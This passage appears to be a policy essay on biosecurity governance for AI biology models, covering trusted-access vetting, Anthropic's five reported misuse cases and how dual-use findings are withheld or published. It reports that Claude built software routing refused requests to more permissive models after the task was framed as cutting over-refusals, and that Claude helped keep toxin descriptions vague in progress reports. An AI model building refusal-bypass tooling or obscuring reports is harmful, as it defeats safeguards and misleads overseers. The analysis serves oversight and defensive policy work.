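Discovery users also get "stricter monitoring than Research" users, so the Research organizations, which have the strongest models, get less scrutiny. There is some reason for this, because OpenAI has reviewed them more thoroughly and they may have commercial secrets to protect. But it assumes that people who pass stricter vetting need less monitoring, and that assumption failed at Fort Detrick if the FBI is right about Ivins. Someone who has passed the hardest check can also do the most damage, so a misuse team should monitor that person at least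 as closely as anyone else.

### Anthropic's verification program

Anthropic took longer to offer its best models to biologists. On August 27, 2026, its *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide, but said researchers in biology and chemistry would "still be limited" to its Opus models. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a program, developed with the US government, to give life scientists access to its Mythos models.

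This became the Life Sciences Verification Program. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations and working with the government to add others in the US and abroad. By November, it was inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2. Approved users get safeguards suited to professional research, while the safeguards for other subjects stay in place. Anthropic keeps their exchanges for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The program also covers Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, where approved users face fewer restrictions on biology than other customers do.

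Approval can be worth a lot to a drug developer. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many medicines, and sent the designs to two outside laboratories for testing. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a usual rate that Anthropic puts at 10% to 15%.

The filters may matter more than the choice of model. On a later protein-design benchmark, Anthropic reported 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off, so a biologist using that version of Opus instead of Mythos would lose little on this task. If other tasks gave similar results, Anthropic could help many more scientists by relaxing the filters on Opus 5.5, its second-best model, for people who pass a fairly light check, while keeping the heavier check for Mythos.

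The US government can also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to a user's conduct. Mythos 5, the version before 5.1, was unavailable for a time because of export controls, and Anthropic then restored it for a set of US organizations with the government's approval. A laboratory that plans a long project around such a model risks losing access before the project is finished.

### Who is left out

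Small companies will struggle with some of OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI suggests dividing sensitive duties among several people as one insider control, which a company with two employees can hardly do. Having to promise to cover a much larger company's legal costs could also put off a startup with little money.

University scientists can apply for GPT-Rosalind more easily in the US than elsewhere. US university laboratories can use a special academic plan, but the head of the laboratory has to apply, and approval doesn't extend to other departments. Scientists elsewhere need an institution with a suitable business agreement. Students and independent researchers can't apply alone.

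OpenAI has tried to widen access. CFOtech reported that qualified organizations without an enterprise account could use an OpenAI-managed workspace. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that in May 2026 the company also began sponsoring outside developers who want to build pandemic preparedness tools with GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI welcomes academic applicants on its *Rosalind Biodefense program* page. These steps help people whose problem is money or paperwork.

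Vetting programs don't help scientists in countries where a company offers no service, because nobody there can apply, however harmless the project. Some of these scientists use the models anyway, and Anthropic has published an account of several who did.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published such evidence. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm, as Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also noted.

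- **Chikungunya.** In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, spread better and evade immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.
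- **Bird flu.** A researcher at a credible institution outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had concealed their location and used an automatically generated username.
- **Orthopoxviruses.** A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It concerned the virus family that includes smallpox and mpox, and the proposed work was to take place at a state-associated laboratory. The aim was to understand how these viruses evade immunity, partly by weakening one of them.
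- **Venom.** A researcher with state support catalogued the toxins of venomous animals and built a system for designing new ones. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the same system could have produced paralyzing agents.
- **Toxins.** A researcher in a national program used Claude to redesign several toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and told it to keep the descriptions of some of them vague in progress reports.

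Anthropic's filters worked best on the viruses they were built for. They blocked the original chikungunya requests and restricted the bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. They let most of the venom and toxin work through because Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. The orthopoxvirus application also passed, since its stated aim was to weaken a virus.

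Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also told governments and the other AI companies affected, and worked with partners to shut down the network behind the platform. The operator was back within days. The platform then began using more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude had written most of the software for this, after someone presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya project also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

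### How much the cases prove

These people looked suspicious partly because of their subject and partly because they were hiding their location. Hiding a location is weaker evidence than it seems, because a scientist in a blocked country can't use Claude openly, whatever the research is about. It shows that someone is in a blocked country but is almost no evidence of their purpose. Anthropic said it banned the users in the venom and toxin cases because of their location.

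Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it linked to state institutions in adversarial countries and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that treated every such project as a threat would have been wrong more than half the time, and probably much more often, because dual-use research usually has a legitimate purpose too.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University, objected that work of this kind isn't suspicious in itself, as Céline Gounder reported in September 2026. The military connection in the chikungunya case, for example, is a reason to ask more questions, but Ivins's institute at Fort Detrick is also military, and its job is to develop vaccines and treatments. Chikungunya has no licensed treatment, and even the vague progress reports may have an innocent explanation, since scientists sometimes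 hide details from competitors until they publish.

Anthropic replies that skilled attackers deliberately make their work look legitimate, and that even the scientists may not know what their research is for. Most of the thousands who worked in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. This warning is fair, but it applies to every legitimate-looking project, so it doesn't help a misuse team tell which ones are dangerous.

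For comparison, Anthropic could run the same 30-day search on accounts at American universities and calculate the share of projects with notable dual-use potential. If the share were similar, the original search would mainly have shown that biologists do dual-use research everywhere. If it were much higher at the state institutions, Koblentz's objection would be weaker.

Thomas Inglesby pointed out that the checks were voluntary. Anthropic deserves credit for making them and for publishing cases that include its own failures. But a company that never looks for misuse will have nothing embarrassing to report, and the public can't distinguish it from a company whose users are harmless.

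Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biology abilities is through programs for trusted users. The cases support its argument about filters, because no filter could have detected what the venom researcher intended, but they support vetting less strongly. If the same person had worked at a drug company in Boston, the project would have looked like normal drug discovery and would probably have qualified for trusted access. Vetting mostly replaces a judgment about purpose with a judgment about the institution. That may be the best available option, but it will favor scientists at famous institutions in friendly countries.

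### Getting better evidence of purpose

A biosafety committee routinely gets much information that a misuse team has to ask for and may not get. At a well-run university, the committee doesn't depend only on what a scientist writes. The University of Alabama's biosafety officer inspects approved laboratories at random every year and investigates accidents and near misses, according to the university's *Project Registration* page. Boise State University's committee can suspend or end a project that breaks the rules, no matter who funds it, according to the university's *IBC Program Guide*.

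| Evidence | Biosafety committee | Misuse team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scientist | A colleague with an employer and a training record | Often only an account; for trusted access, an applicant or organization that has passed checks |
| The project | A full written plan | Separate questions and drafts, plus a description of planned use if the organization applied for access |
| The laboratory | Visits and inspections | No direct view |
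| Accidents and misuse | Its own investigations | Its own monitoring, and whatever the customer reports |
| Daily work | Little, between inspections | Most exchanges with the model, as far as its privacy terms allow |

The evidence in the last row can reveal a lot. In the toxin case, the people who received the progress reports saw only vague descriptions, while Anthropic also saw the instruction to make them vague. A biosafety committee would rarely see a scientist's private drafts. But the company loses this evidence if it doesn't keep the exchanges. The chikungunya platform got its access through an arrangement under which Anthropic stored none of the content, and its users were still reaching Claude that way after the bans.

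A misuse team could use some of the committee's knowledge by asking applicants for their project's approval number and a contact at the biosafety office who can confirm it. US institutions now post their committee minutes, so the team could check some approvals without contacting anyone. A grant number and a confirmation from the employer would also be hard for an outsider to fake.

This works best for laboratory research. Many of the scientists who would benefit most from GPT-Rosalind work only on computers. OpenAI names bioinformaticians and computational biologists among the people the model suits best. These scientists may have no biosafety approval because they never needed it. OpenAI could instead ask them for a one-page project description and the name of a senior scientist who will take responsibility for the work.

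The description would also be useful after approval. Under OpenAI's terms, an organization may use its access only for the activities in its approved application. A monitor can then notice when someone who applied to study cancer genes starts asking how a virus spreads, which is much easier than deciding whether a question about viruses is suspicious in general. Scientists do follow unexpected results into new subjects, so the first response should be to ask them to update the description.

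The scientists in the five cases apparently had no such chance to explain themselves. Anthropic describes investigations, bans and reports to the authorities, but doesn't mention asking the scientists what they were doing. There are good reasons not to warn someone who may be building a weapon. But the venom researcher had an explicit medical aim, and Anthropic banned them because of their location, so asking would have had little downside.

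### Matching access to the hazard

Putting every biologist through the strictest check would be enormously expensive, and most of the spending would not improve safety. To avoid this, two proposals would base the strictness of each person's check on what they want to use.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from it. The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

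| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Conditions for access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | A verified identity and a physical security key |
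| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or medicines | Approval of the specific use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

At the lower levels, the data's owner mostly wants to know who someone is. From BDL-3 upward, the person also needs approval for a particular use. This order makes sense because checking an identity takes less work than judging a project.

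The secure environment adds protection that doesn't depend on judging anyone correctly. Scientists send their analysis to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. This would have made theft harder for someone like Ivins, if the FBI is right about him, because even an approved user couldn't take the original data. A model that stays on a lab's own servers offers some of the same protection, since users get its answers but not the model itself.

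Some evidence suggests that restricting data works. When the developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, the model did noticeably worse on tasks about viruses. But the levels are based on the assumption that a model needs detailed experimental data to learn the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If such models keep improving, harmless-looking data at the lower levels could become dangerous. The plan also covers only new data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

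They would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, since health officials need to share that data quickly. AI labs should plan for the same situation, for example by deciding which health agencies would get immediate access to their strongest biology models and for how long.

The other proposal applies to the AI tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which Carter wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. It proposes basing access to a tool on its risk and verifying that users have a legitimate reason to use it, while keeping it available to responsible scientists everywhere. Managed access also protects a tool's other safeguards, which people can remove if they can download the model.

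University researchers build many of these tools and can't afford to run an identity-checking service. Carter therefore wants funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. That would give developers a reason to keep a risky tool on a supervised platform, but it can't help with tools people have already downloaded.

Carter also asks platforms to use transparent criteria and apply them consistently. AI companies could go further and publish how many organizations applied for trusted access, how many they accepted and how long decisions took, broken down by country and size of organization. These figures wouldn't reveal anything about a pathogen or a filter. They would show if small laboratories waited three times as long as drug companies, or if almost no one outside the US was accepted, and the company could then fix the problem or explain why the difference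 was justified.

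## Reviewing and withholding findings before publication

A company can check who uses its model, but anyone can read a published finding. The definition of an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) includes true information that might spread but hasn't yet, so even an unpublished file on a laboratory's server can be one.

Bostrom also divides information hazards into types, and *types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the three that matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing people's attention to something dangerous that is already known. A reviewer who deletes a sequence from a paper removes the data hazard, but the idea hazard remains because readers still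 learn that the work can be done.

### The reviewer's choices

An editor or a lab's publication reviewer has five main options.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish in full | Defenders need the details, or attackers already have them | Nobody can take the information back |
| Delay | Someone is working on a fix | Another team may publish first |
| Redact | The danger lies in a few details that most readers don't need | Skilled readers may work out what is missing |
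| Share with a few | Some people need the details to protect others | Someone has to choose them, and any of them could leak |
| Refuse | Even the general result would help attackers | The authors can publish elsewhere |

Wasil and colleagues point out that a lab can release a withheld finding later but can't take back one it has released. This favors waiting when reviewers are unsure. But while the lab waits, outsiders can't check the result, and people who could use it to protect themselves don't know about it.

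### The editors' statement of 2003

In early 2003, little more than a year after the anthrax letters, 32 journal editors, most of them working in the United States, announced voluntary guidelines for papers that someone could misuse. Ron Atlas, then president of the American Society for Microbiology, asked all journals to join because one country couldn't do it alone, according to The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*.

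*Dual dual-use research of concern* reiterates that a paper has to contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. It also says that editors should take security concerns seriously and set up ways to review papers that raise them. Editors should consider changing or refusing a paper if the possible harm of publishing it outweighs the benefit to society.

The requirement for reproducible detail conflicts with the advice to remove dangerous information, and the conflict is worst in the most important papers. The editors also didn't explain how to weigh harm against benefit, so each journal had to work that out alone.

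Journals have rarely had to make this choice. The counts above from ASM and Nature's publisher add up to 31 flagged papers out of 90,000, or about one in 2,900. Funders also found few cases. Rappert recounts that by the end of 2006 the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, had picked out three proposals for extra security scrutiny and judged that none was a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more and rejected both because the science was weak.

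Many journal editors were not looking for dual-use research. David Resnik and colleagues at a US government health institute surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, 12 of those (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without ever having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. The leading journals have since improved, and roughly half of the top life-science journals now have a relevant policy, compared with only 22% of top AI journals.

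ASM's journals have one of the more thorough review systems. *Biorisk Management Case Study* describes how software searches every manuscript for worrying phrases and the names of select agents, and how staff work through a set of questions. The human check is important because keyword searches easily flag the wrong work, as the AI filters discussed earlier show.

Journals usually publish papers even when they consider them dangerous. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, editors and their advisers eventually approved the best-known disputed papers, which were on the 1918 flu virus, horsepox, and the bird flu viruses H5N1 and H7N1. Some publishers claim stronger powers. In *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer reserves the right to refuse a paper and to correct, retract or remove one it has already published. Removing a paper does little about copies that readers have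 saved, so in practice it is mostly a way to express disapproval.

Authors can also post a paper online as a preprint, before any journal has reviewed it. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some kind of screening before posting papers. A dangerous paper could go up on one of the others without anyone checking it.

AI labs have even fewer outside checks, because they often publish on their own websites, where no editor can stop them. Any review then has to be done by the lab itself or by outsiders it invites.

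### The bird flu papers

The hardest case for the editors' system came in 2011, when Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its H5N1 paper to Science and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to Nature. NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier had already announced his result at a flu conference that September.

The journals asked the NSABB for advice. In December 2011 its members voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They recommended publishing only versions without the information needed to repeat the experiments. They thought the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds didn't justify the security risk. They were also concerned, though less so, about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work.

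According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said that people with a legitimate need to know should still get the details. Officials tracking bird flu in Asia, for example, couldn't look for the mutations without knowing which ones they were.

In January 2012 flu researchers began the voluntary pause described earlier, which gave officials time to work out such an arrangement, but they didn't manage to. In February the World Health Organization held a meeting of experts, who heard non-public information about the experiments. They concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full, once someone had settled how to explain the work to the public.

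The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. This time the members voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. They did so partly because the revised version of Fouchier's paper made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air hadn't died of it, and because officials made a stronger case that knowing the mutations would help with surveillance.

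Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, complained to NIH afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. Even if the speakers were right, NIH was an awkward choice to organize the meeting because it had funded the research.

The Dutch government then delayed Fouchier's paper for another month. It decided that sending the revised version to an American journal counted as exporting sensitive technology, which required a license. Fouchier objected that his work was basic research and therefore exempt. He threatened to submit the paper without a license but eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the license in late April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

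Fouchier's employer, Erasmus MC, went to court over whether a scientist needs an export license to publish. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 for procedural reasons, without deciding the question. The case shows that a government can find a legal way to hold back a paper if it looks hard enough. But export law was designed for shipments of goods and technology, and the officials who apply it aren't necessarily good at judging what a paper adds to public health.

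### Why redaction failed

Nobody had the authority to decide who could see the withheld details. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no single government could run the system, because one of the teams was in the Netherlands and the journals had readers everywhere. A US agency would also have caused resentment if it had chosen which Indonesian or Egyptian scientists deserved the information, because the outbreaks were in those countries.

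US policy also made no provision for publishing only part of a paper. Under a presidential directive from 1985, the results of basic research are either free to publish or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* calls classification impractical in this case, because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The only way around this was to use export controls, as the Dutch did. By March, then, redaction was no longer an option, and the NSABB had to choose between a full paper and none. Some of the members who changed their votes may still have thought redaction was the best answer, had it been workable.

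The information had also begun to spread. Scientists had heard Fouchier's talk, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had read drafts. Redacting a paper protects much less when an unknown number of people already have a full copy.

All of this happened because the review came after the experiments. If NIH had raised the question before it funded the work, it could have written terms for handling the results into the grant, and the scientists could have refused the money if they didn't like them. Instead, the board asked them in December 2011 to give up something they had already earned.

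Redaction would mostly have delayed replication, and only if nobody leaked the drafts. A well-equipped laboratory could probably have reached the same result without the paper, because it knew the result was possible. Less capable groups would have had more trouble.

### A toxin that seemed untreatable

Withholding worked more smoothly in 2013. Scientists at the California Department of Public Health had found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, in a sample from a baby with botulism. Their tests suggested that existing antitoxins didn't work well against it. They consulted several US agencies and published their findings in the Journal of Infectious Diseases without the toxin's genetic sequence, planning to withhold it until there was a treatment.

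This was a sensible arrangement. The hazard was in the data, which most readers didn't need. The authors had consulted the government before publication and had a condition for ending the secrecy.

But they were wrong about the danger. In 2015 CDC scientists reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and that the antitoxin against type A, which had been available all along, neutralized it.

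The journal had withheld something that turned out to be less dangerous than it looked. Given their test results, the researchers couldn't have just assumed it was safer, and the mistake seems to have done little harm. But withholding the sequence also made the mistake harder to find, which is more worrying. Other specialists could have compared the sequence with known toxins and suspected early on that a familiar antitoxin would work, but few people had access to it. A reviewer who restricts a finding because of a frightening test result should send the material to at least one independent laboratory to repeat the test.

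### An extinct virus

In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that probably no longer exists in nature. A drug company paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox isn't known to be a serious threat to people, but critics objected because the work showed that someone might use a similar method to recreate smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century.

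Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the result in late 2016, and Science reported it in July 2017. PLOS ONE published the paper in January 2018 after the journal's committee on dual-use research reviewed it and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The committee had a fair argument, because earlier teams had already recreated other viruses and specialists had long expected that horsepox could be recreated too. The benefits were less convincing. Safer smallpox vaccines already existed, and researchers could have studied horsepox as a vaccine using a stored sample, if they could get one. If the committee made a mistake, it was allowing publication of work that should have been withheld, the opposite of the mistake in the botulinum case.

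Nobody can tell yet whether publishing the paper was a mistake. No one is known to have used it to make smallpox, but eight years without an attack is weak evidence about a method that will be available permanently. The CDC, by contrast, could settle the question about the toxin with one set of experiments. A decision to publish can be proved wrong only once it is too late, so journals will find out more often that they were too cautious than that they were too open. Over time that could push editors toward publishing, even if both errors are equally common.

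By the time PLOS ONE's reviewers saw the horsepox paper, they could no longer do much about the idea hazard, because the news that a small team had succeeded had been out for about half a year. They could still have asked the authors to leave out practical details. The time to ask whether the demonstration was worth having was before Evans began the work.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company released a small version and withheld the largest, fearing people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the largest in November.

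OpenAI called this a staged release. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model for propaganda. OpenAI worked on software to detect the model's output. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay didn't give OpenAI control over the technology. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model of the same size, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had withheld the model but described in a paper how it worked, so anyone with enough money and skill could repeat the work, much as a good flu laboratory could have repeated Fouchier's.

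Many researchers at the time thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity. The lack of harm doesn't prove them right, because nine months is a short time and OpenAI had no good way to count misuse by people who had downloaded the model. But GPT-2 was far weaker than the models that hundreds of millions of people now use, so the immediate danger was probably small. As in the botulinum toxin case, the cautious decision did little harm but also seems to have had little benefit.

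The practice of staged release has lasted. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, where it could block users, and companies still release their strongest abilities in stages. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but to limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is much stronger than the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI could not recall a copy once it was out, because OpenAI can now see what the testers do and can slow or stop the release.

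### A study that arranged access first

The best example of sharing findings with a few people is a paper that Science published in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organizations tested whether AI protein-design tools could get past these checks, and found that the software missed many AI-designed variants of known dangerous proteins. They designed the variants on computers and never made them, so they don't know how many would have worked.

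The team treated the gap as a software flaw, telling the US government and the companies concerned before the public. Developers then updated the screening software, and the updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to be harmful. The team published about a year and a half after most of that work, when readers could do much less harm with the information.

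Publishing everything would still have helped people search for the remaining 3%, so the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. IBBIS checks who applicants are and why they need the material, and those it approves sign an agreement on how they'll use it. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is, as in the proposal for biological data described earlier. IBBIS can lift restrictions that are no longer necessary, and the arrangement includes a plan for passing the material to another organization if IBBIS closes.

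This arrangement supplies nearly everything the NSABB lacked in 2012. IBBIS, a non-governmental body, chooses the recipients, and Science agreed to this before it published the paper. IBBIS also didn't write the paper, so it doesn't have an author's possible temptation to refuse rivals or critics.

However, few people need the restricted part of the Wittmann study, mainly developers of screening software and scientists who want to check the results, so the system had an easier job than it would have had with the H5N1 details in 2012. Health officials and flu laboratories in dozens of countries had a claim to those details, and one leak would have made them public. IBBIS would also find it harder to judge applicants if hundreds applied each month. The published paper also carries an idea hazard, because readers learn from it that AI-designed proteins can get past older software, and this left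 companies that hadn't installed the updates more exposed than before.

For a misuse team, a new way of getting past a model's safeguards closely resembles a dangerous biology finding. The team can tell other labs first, give them a set time to fix their models, and then publish the general finding. It can give the working prompts to an outside body that shares them with researchers who test safeguards.

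### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, and published some of them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30 Anthropic also published findings about lattices, mathematical structures used in several of the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

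In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and had restricted internal access to the findings. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards.

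It is reasonable to decide when to publish an attack on a system by how many people rely on that system. If nobody does, cryptographers can learn from the attack without giving criminals anything to break. If millions of people do, they need time to replace the system before the attack is published.

Replacing cryptography takes far longer than patching an ordinary software flaw because it means changing software and equipment in banks, hospitals, phones and government offices. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years on their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even then, a spy who has stored old encrypted messages may be able to read them later. Defenses are slow to put in place, as they are in biology, so biology's caution about publishing fits this problem better than the approach used in ordinary computer security.

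### The price of saying little

The companies and the government had talked privately since the summer, and according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), nothing leaked for months. But they couldn't keep completely quiet, because they wanted thousands of organizations to switch to the new standards quickly. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and breaks other countries' codes, publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography without naming the weak systems.

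Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a confusing week of online speculation about the secret findings. The speculation began with damage to well-known encryption methods and grew to the idea that banks might be exposed within days. Many people also mixed up the findings with Anthropic's published work on lattices, which is unrelated. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost much of its value. Three days after the NSA's warning, a joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic cleared up some of the confusion, but it didn't reveal whether the findings only weaken the systems or could break them completely.

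Government reassurance hadn't stopped the rumors. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, noted on December 4 that the US authorities had already judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The companies' joint statement might have helped more if it had come out with the first warning. A lab that plans to withhold a finding should write its public explanation beforehand. It can safely say which of its published work is unrelated to the finding, since that doesn't help an attacker.

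Withheld methods may not stay secret for long. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within months of each other, and VandeHei reports that Google had made similar progress, though to a lesser extent. When several teams reach a result independently, another will probably follow. Withholding the methods gives people time to change their systems, but they would still need to change them.

### Whether to slow the research itself

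Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, with time for assessment and fixes, but she objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. If the experts stop trying, everyone goes on depending on systems whose weaknesses nobody has looked for. She also doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few AI labs.

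Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement, so none of them is neutral. The argument is still a good one for cryptography. It would be much weaker if applied to research on making pathogens more dangerous, because people can't replace the human immune system the way they can, slowly, replace a broken cipher.

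The US government seems to disagree with her, at least for now. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

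The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. AI companies still largely handle their own security, and a pause would keep them from developing new methods that could be stolen. Goldwasser's point about foreign researchers doesn't fully answer this concern, because stealing a result is faster than discovering it.

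A narrower pause could meet both concerns. Labs could stop improving attacks on the systems people are about to abandon and keep testing the ones they're moving to. Once people have decided to replace an old system, defenders learn little from a stronger attack on it except how much to hurry. But they need attacks on the new standards to find out whether the replacement is safe before everyone has installed it. Lipsitch and Inglesby made a similar argument about flu when they asked what safer research the same money could fund.

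The NSA is also considering more permanent rules, according to the Reuters sources. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see important findings first. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Redaction failed in 2012 because no one had the authority to choose who received the redacted details. Letting the government decide would solve that problem.

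The NSA may be the wrong body to hold that authority alone. Because it breaks codes, it has a reason to keep a useful weakness secret and exploit it, even when the public would want it fixed. Bloomfield and colleagues' principle of a neutral arbiter applies here. The agency that defends ordinary companies and hospitals could receive each finding at the same time as the NSA, and the government could set a deadline for warning the makers of the affected systems.

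### Deciding before the work starts

The H5N1 scientists, the government and the journals began to discuss who could see the details only after many people had seen them. Wittmann's team had decided this by the time its paper came out. Planning explains most of the difference, though Wittmann's team also had a less contentious subject.

US biology policy has moved in the same direction. Under the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy, the risk plan for a doubtful project can include, as a safeguard, notifying journals before submitting a manuscript. This would give editors a warning that Science and Nature never had. But the policy doesn't set up a body like IBBIS, so the 2012 question of who may see material that an editor withholds is still open.

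An AI lab can do this more easily than a university, because it approves its own hazardous tests, owns the results and publishes them itself. The written plan for a test, described earlier, could include a page about the findings:

- Who will read the first draft, and where will the team store it?
- Who decides whether to publish, and which of them didn't work on the project?
- Which outside people would need the full result to protect others, and who will check them?
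- Who hears first if the result is much worse than expected?
- What event would end the secrecy, and on what date will someone look at the decision again if it hasn't happened?

Suppose a team wants to test whether a new model can get past the screening of DNA orders. Before the test, it could agree with IBBIS on how to store any successful designs, name the screening companies it would tell, and promise to publish a summary once the companies have updated their software or after six months, whichever comes first. Without the six-month limit, a company that is slow to update could delay publication forever. The reviewers could extend the limit if publishing then would be dangerous, but they would have to give a reason.

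Some findings will be unexpected, as the mousepox result was. Project plans can't cover these, so the lab also needs a standing list of people to call and a rule that staff stop sharing drafts of such findings until someone on the list has answered.

Researchers may resist withholding findings because they want credit, and a rival who publishes first will get it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that labs time-stamp withheld findings and store them in private repositories. Researchers could then prove they found something first without publishing it. This won't fully make up for a missing paper when someone applies for a job, but it removes one reason to rush to publish.

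A lab could also misuse its power to withhold by calling a finding an "information hazard" when it is merely embarrassing, such as a test in which the lab's safeguards failed badly. Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction in its risk reports protects against this only partly, because readers can't judge the reason for a redaction without seeing what was removed. The outside members of the committee that approves hazardous tests could read the uncut version and publish one sentence on whether they agree with the cuts. They should consider whether each missing passage could help an attacker or would only be useful to the lab's critics.
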